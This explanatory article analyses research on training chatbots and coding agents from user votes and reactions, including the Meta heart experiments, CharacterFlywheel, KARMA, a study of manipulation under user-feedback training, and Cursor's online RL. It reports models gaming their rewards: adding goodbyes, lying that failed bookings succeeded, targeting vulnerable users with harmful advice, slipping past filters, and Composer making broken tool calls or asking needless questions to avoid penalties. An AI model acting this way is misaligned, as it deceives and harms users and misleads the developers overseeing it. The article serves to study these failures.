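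Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data. If they kept that advantage, their rise from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would increase hearts by only about 2%. In that case, most of the 28% gain must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone. The goodbyes were the easiest hack to notice, but removing them would not show whether the warmer answers were any better.

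Repeated selection can quickly make a rare habit common. If a goodbye always beat the other candidates, choosing the best of four would raise the share of goodbyes from 0.72% to 2.8% in one round and to 37% after two more. Training lasted about 10,000 steps, so the final share would have been far higher if goodbyes had always won and nothing had limited their spread.

The fall in helpfulness is harder to judge. Han and colleagues describe it as a 16% drop for the aggressive version, but that percentage means little because they trained the helpfulness model on pairwise labels, so its scores have no natural zero. It is more useful to convert the score differences into preference rates with the Bradley-Terry formula. If the aggressive version's answer scored 0.25 lower on every prompt, annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, with a difference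 of 0.07, the figure would be about 52%.

The heart-prediction model still predicted hearts reasonably well after training had targeted it. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, both within the margins of error of the live results. But hearts had become a worse measure of a good conversation, and a more accurate vote-prediction model would not fix that. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that a goodbye would be rewarded at the end of a conversation but not at the beginning.

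This experiment used the presence or absence of hearts, not downvotes. Training a model to avoid downvotes could encourage different shortcuts, such as complying with dangerous requests, because users dislike refusals.

### Why CharacterFlywheel stopped short of direct optimisation

*CharacterFlywheel*, the Meta project that trains chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, judged vote-prediction models unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning. The models predicted five reactions: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a written comment, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes.

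They give four reasons. The models can predict votes just by recognising the activity, and they rely too much on the user's earlier mood.

Delayed feedback is another problem. Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question, then click it when they get a concrete answer. If a chatbot asks what "inactive" means before it writes a command to delete inactive accounts, the question may be the most valuable part of the exchange, but the user upvotes the command. A model trained on these votes learns to skip the question and write a long answer.

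The developers also found an ending bias. Like the hearts on Meta AI, thumbs-up votes cluster at the end of conversations, where people exchange thanks and good wishes. The developers compare the result with the sycophancy in ChatGPT.

The researchers kept only the most consistent models, which predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, and used them to help choose training examples. In this process, called rejection sampling, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the best one is added to the fine-tuning data if its score is high enough. A reward model trained on annotators' pairwise labels provided the main ranking, and the other models' predictions supplied additional scores. The researchers left out the thumbs-down model, so the project provides no evidence that using predicted downvotes improves a chatbot.

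Choosing the best of $k$ answers limits the damage that a bad score can do, because it can make any particular answer at most $k$ times as probable in the new training data as it was before. But that limit applies only to a single round, and the Meta AI experiment shows that a habit can still spread when selection and training alternate many times.

#### What went wrong with version 12

The failure of version 12, which the developers also cite as a reason for caution, is weak evidence against votes. Their preference reward model favoured version 12's answers over the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, but in only 43.7% on internal traffic. In a live test, the share of days on which people used the characters barely changed, and active users used them 2.9% less.

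The preference reward model had learned from annotators' comparisons of answers. Vote predictions may have played some part, since the project's general description of its reward includes them as auxiliary signals, but the developers don't report training version 12 to win votes. The failure mainly shows that a policy can overfit to a reward model trained on ranked preference data too.

The developers responded by advising that this win rate stay below 65%. Their own results give that limit little support, because version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and was one of their most successful versions, with gains of 8.8% and 11.2% on the two measures of use. The gap between a version's two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and 11 points for version 14.

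### KARMA and the limits of predicting forum scores

Forum votes are a different test because most voters are bystanders, not the person receiving the answer. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model on about 400,000 Reddit comments from 14,000 communities. They hoped it would teach language models to "read the room", for example by recognising when a joke is appropriate.

Their rule labels a comment good if its score is at least 40% of the score of the comment or post it replies to, and bad otherwise. This adjusts for the size of the audience, but a bad label often has little to do with downvotes. A reply with a score of 39 counts as bad under a comment with a score of 100. A reply that nobody has voted on has Reddit's starting score of 1, so it counts as good under a comment with a score of 2. If the rule applies unchanged to negative scores, a reply at −3 counts as good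 under a comment at −10.

The reward model, a Llama model with one billion parameters, predicted these labels correctly 70.8% of the time. Scott and Roberts used it to train six models from the Falcon, Llama and Pythia families with PPO. They trained each model once on prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations and once on Reddit conversations.

Every model improved slightly on a test of recognising humour, where guessing would score about 0.5. The largest gain was from 0.498 to 0.527, and several were 0.01 or less, so the models remained poor at recognising jokes.

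#### Did votes make the models less truthful?

Scott and Roberts' factuality results are more mixed than their statement that factuality fell in every condition. They tested models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge.

| | Trained on ordinary chat | Trained on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Fell in all six models | Fell in three models, rose in three |
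| MMLU | Fell slightly in all six models | Fell slightly in all six models |

The three models that improved on TruthfulQA all belong to the Pythia family. The 70-million-parameter and one-billion-parameter models finished with almost exactly the same score despite their difference in size, which makes it doubtful that they had become more truthful. Still, because three models improved, the results don't support a loss on both tests in every condition.

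The results for ordinary chat are more informative because the models saw no Reddit text during this training. All six still became less truthful, so the cause may lie in the reward. Readers may upvote a confident or funny comment whether or not it is true. The small MMLU losses suggest that the models hadn't simply forgotten what they knew. But the researchers didn't test another reward for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the drop in truthfulness came from Reddit's votes and how much from the training method.

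Unlike in GPT-4o, sycophancy fell in five of the six models after they were trained on ordinary chat, though the overall change wasn't statistically significant. This may be because forum readers gain nothing from a reply that flatters someone else, whereas chatbot users vote on replies that flatter them. The Llama model was the exception, and the researchers suspect it could hack the reward more easily because it was related to the reward model.

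#### A better predictor and a worse reward

Scott and Roberts built a second reward model that was also given the name of the community and the time of posting, which raised accuracy at predicting the labels by 3 to 4%. They then used each reward model to train two small language models.

The more accurate predictor was a worse reward for Falcon-1B than the simpler reward model. Falcon-1B's humour score fell to 0.491, below its score before training. Its toxicity score, where lower is better, rose to 0.100, compared with 0.041 with the simpler model, and its sycophancy score rose to 0.593, compared with 0.383. For Pythia-1B, the more accurate predictor led to worse humour and bias scores but better toxicity and sycophancy scores.

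The community and time of posting help predict votes, but a policy can't change either by writing a better reply. A reward model that relies on them may learn less about which replies are good. Developers should therefore evaluate the policy trained with a vote-prediction model as well as the model's accuracy. Falcon-1B shows that better vote prediction can make a worse reward, but two small models aren't enough to establish how often this happens.

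### Manipulating the people who vote

Some users reward answers that harm them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns from such users. Language models simulated the users and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so no real person was at risk. In each round, the researchers had the current model talk to simulated users, trained it on their votes with KTO, and used the updated model in the next round.

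In the experiments, simulated users asked for support with a problem such as drug use, help with a booking, advice about trying something harmful, or the model's view on a political question. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and behaved well in most of these conversations. When every user rewarded bad answers, it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to downvote the model when it admitted the failure, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip by questioning whether the weather was good enough. The downvotes were sincere reactions to bad news, so vote filters designed to detect trolls would not have caught them.

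#### Why a vulnerable minority is enough

Williams and colleagues found that a model can learn harmful behaviour from the few users who reward it, even when most users don't, if it can tell the two groups apart. In the conversations about personal problems, they made only 2% of users vulnerable and gave the model a short description of each user's character. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users while giving the others appropriate advice. The same thing happened when cues other than gullibility distinguished the vulnerable users.

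Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and good advice gets a thumbs-up from 40% of them and 60% of other users. Suppose also that harmful advice gets one from 80% of vulnerable users and 10% of the others.

| Policy | Share of users who click thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Good advice to everyone | 59.6% |
| Harmful advice to everyone | 11.4% |
| Harmful advice to vulnerable users only | 60.4% |

Training favours targeting because it wins the most votes, but targeting raises the overall rate by less than one percentage point. A developer who monitors that rate would see a small improvement and no sign of harm.

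A model has less opportunity to exploit an individual's weaknesses when paid annotators, rather than users, judge its answers. It usually has no information about the annotator, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. A user's conversation contains many clues about that user.

#### How far safety data and filtering helped

Williams and colleagues first mixed safety data into each round of training. They took ranked pairs from two public datasets and split them into good and bad examples for KTO. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. However, they improved the model's results on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

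It worked better to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and filter out those in which the assistant behaved harmfully. The researchers tried guiding it with a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried adding the rejected conversations to the training data as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every setting, and combining two versions that had each helped did not add their benefits together.

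In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect. The model could learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter, even when most of the obviously harmful ones had been removed.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the trained models and the original. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared because the benchmark questions contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. A developer has to examine the model's answers to the kinds of users and prompts in the training data, including small groups of users. A language model can help find open encouragement of harm in these answers, but it may miss subtle steering.

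The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers designed the users to reward harm. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most people wouldn't behave in some of these ways, but argue that a small minority would be enough. The experiments show that a model trained with KTO can find and exploit such a minority, but they don't measure how often real users vote this way or how much their votes would change a model that is also trained on many other rewards.

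### Using votes to predict reactions

Votes come from real users, so they can help predict how people will receive a new model, even if training directly on them is risky.

Han and colleagues used their heart-prediction model to score ten versions of Meta's chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. They hadn't trained any of these versions directly to win hearts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta observed in live tests. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is a strong correlation. Before releasing a version, Meta could therefore identify whether users would probably like it less.

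The score predicts only how many hearts a version will attract. The researchers found that it was poor at separating true answers from false ones, and they recommend combining it with separate checks of factuality, helpfulness and safety. They also warn that slower signals, such as whether users return, can be much harder to predict from a single answer.

The same model is safer for checking finished versions than as a reward in training. A developer who compares ten versions has only ten options, so the comparison applies very little selection pressure. Training selects among thousands of candidate answers at every stage, and each selection can strengthen whatever habit raises the score.

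### Accepted and rejected code suggestions

Code completion is better suited to direct training on users' reactions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company Cursor trains a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion or ignores it. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

The reward in their simplified example is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

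$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model's expected reward is therefore higher if it shows a suggestion when $p$ is above 25% and shows nothing when $p$ is below. In general, if acceptance adds $a$ to the reward and rejection subtracts $b$, the threshold is $b/(a+b)$. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further ones.

Pairwise labels couldn't set such a threshold, because they don't show whether either suggestion is worth interrupting a programmer for. The negative signal is also essential, because a model rewarded for acceptances but not penalized for rejections would show a suggestion every time.

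After this training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$), so the improvement came from removing unwanted ones. If programmers had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, still accept about 25, and reject about 54 instead of 75.

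This signal is better than a thumbs-down for three reasons. Programmers accept or reject every suggestion they see, so the data doesn't depend on who chooses to vote. They also have a practical reason to judge carefully, because they have to work with the code they accept. Finally, the data is almost entirely on-policy, because Jackson and colleagues can release a new version and collect reactions to it within two hours.

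A rejection can still be misleading. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar open-source system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't accept it within ten seconds. A good suggestion can therefore become a negative example because the programmer stopped to think or answered the phone. An acceptance can be misleading too, since the programmer may not notice a subtle bug until later. The model also receives no feedback on suggestions it doesn't show, so user feedback can't reveal that it is withholding good ones.

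#### From suggestions to coding agents

Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks, and can train and release a new version in about five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. Measuring whether edits remain in the code usefully supplements users' initial reactions, because programmers have had time to discover mistakes.

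The larger task also made new kinds of reward hacking possible. According to a daily.dev summary of Cursor's post, Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken requests to its software tools, and to postpone edits by asking unnecessary questions. On Meta's character chatbots, votes instead discouraged useful questions, because users saved their thumbs-up for the final answer.

Both of Composer's tricks avoided a penalty by leaving the user with no edit to reject. A model that suggests code is right to withhold a suggestion when the programmer would probably reject it. But a programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug needs an attempt or an honest explanation of the obstacle, so the reward has to penalize leaving the work undone.
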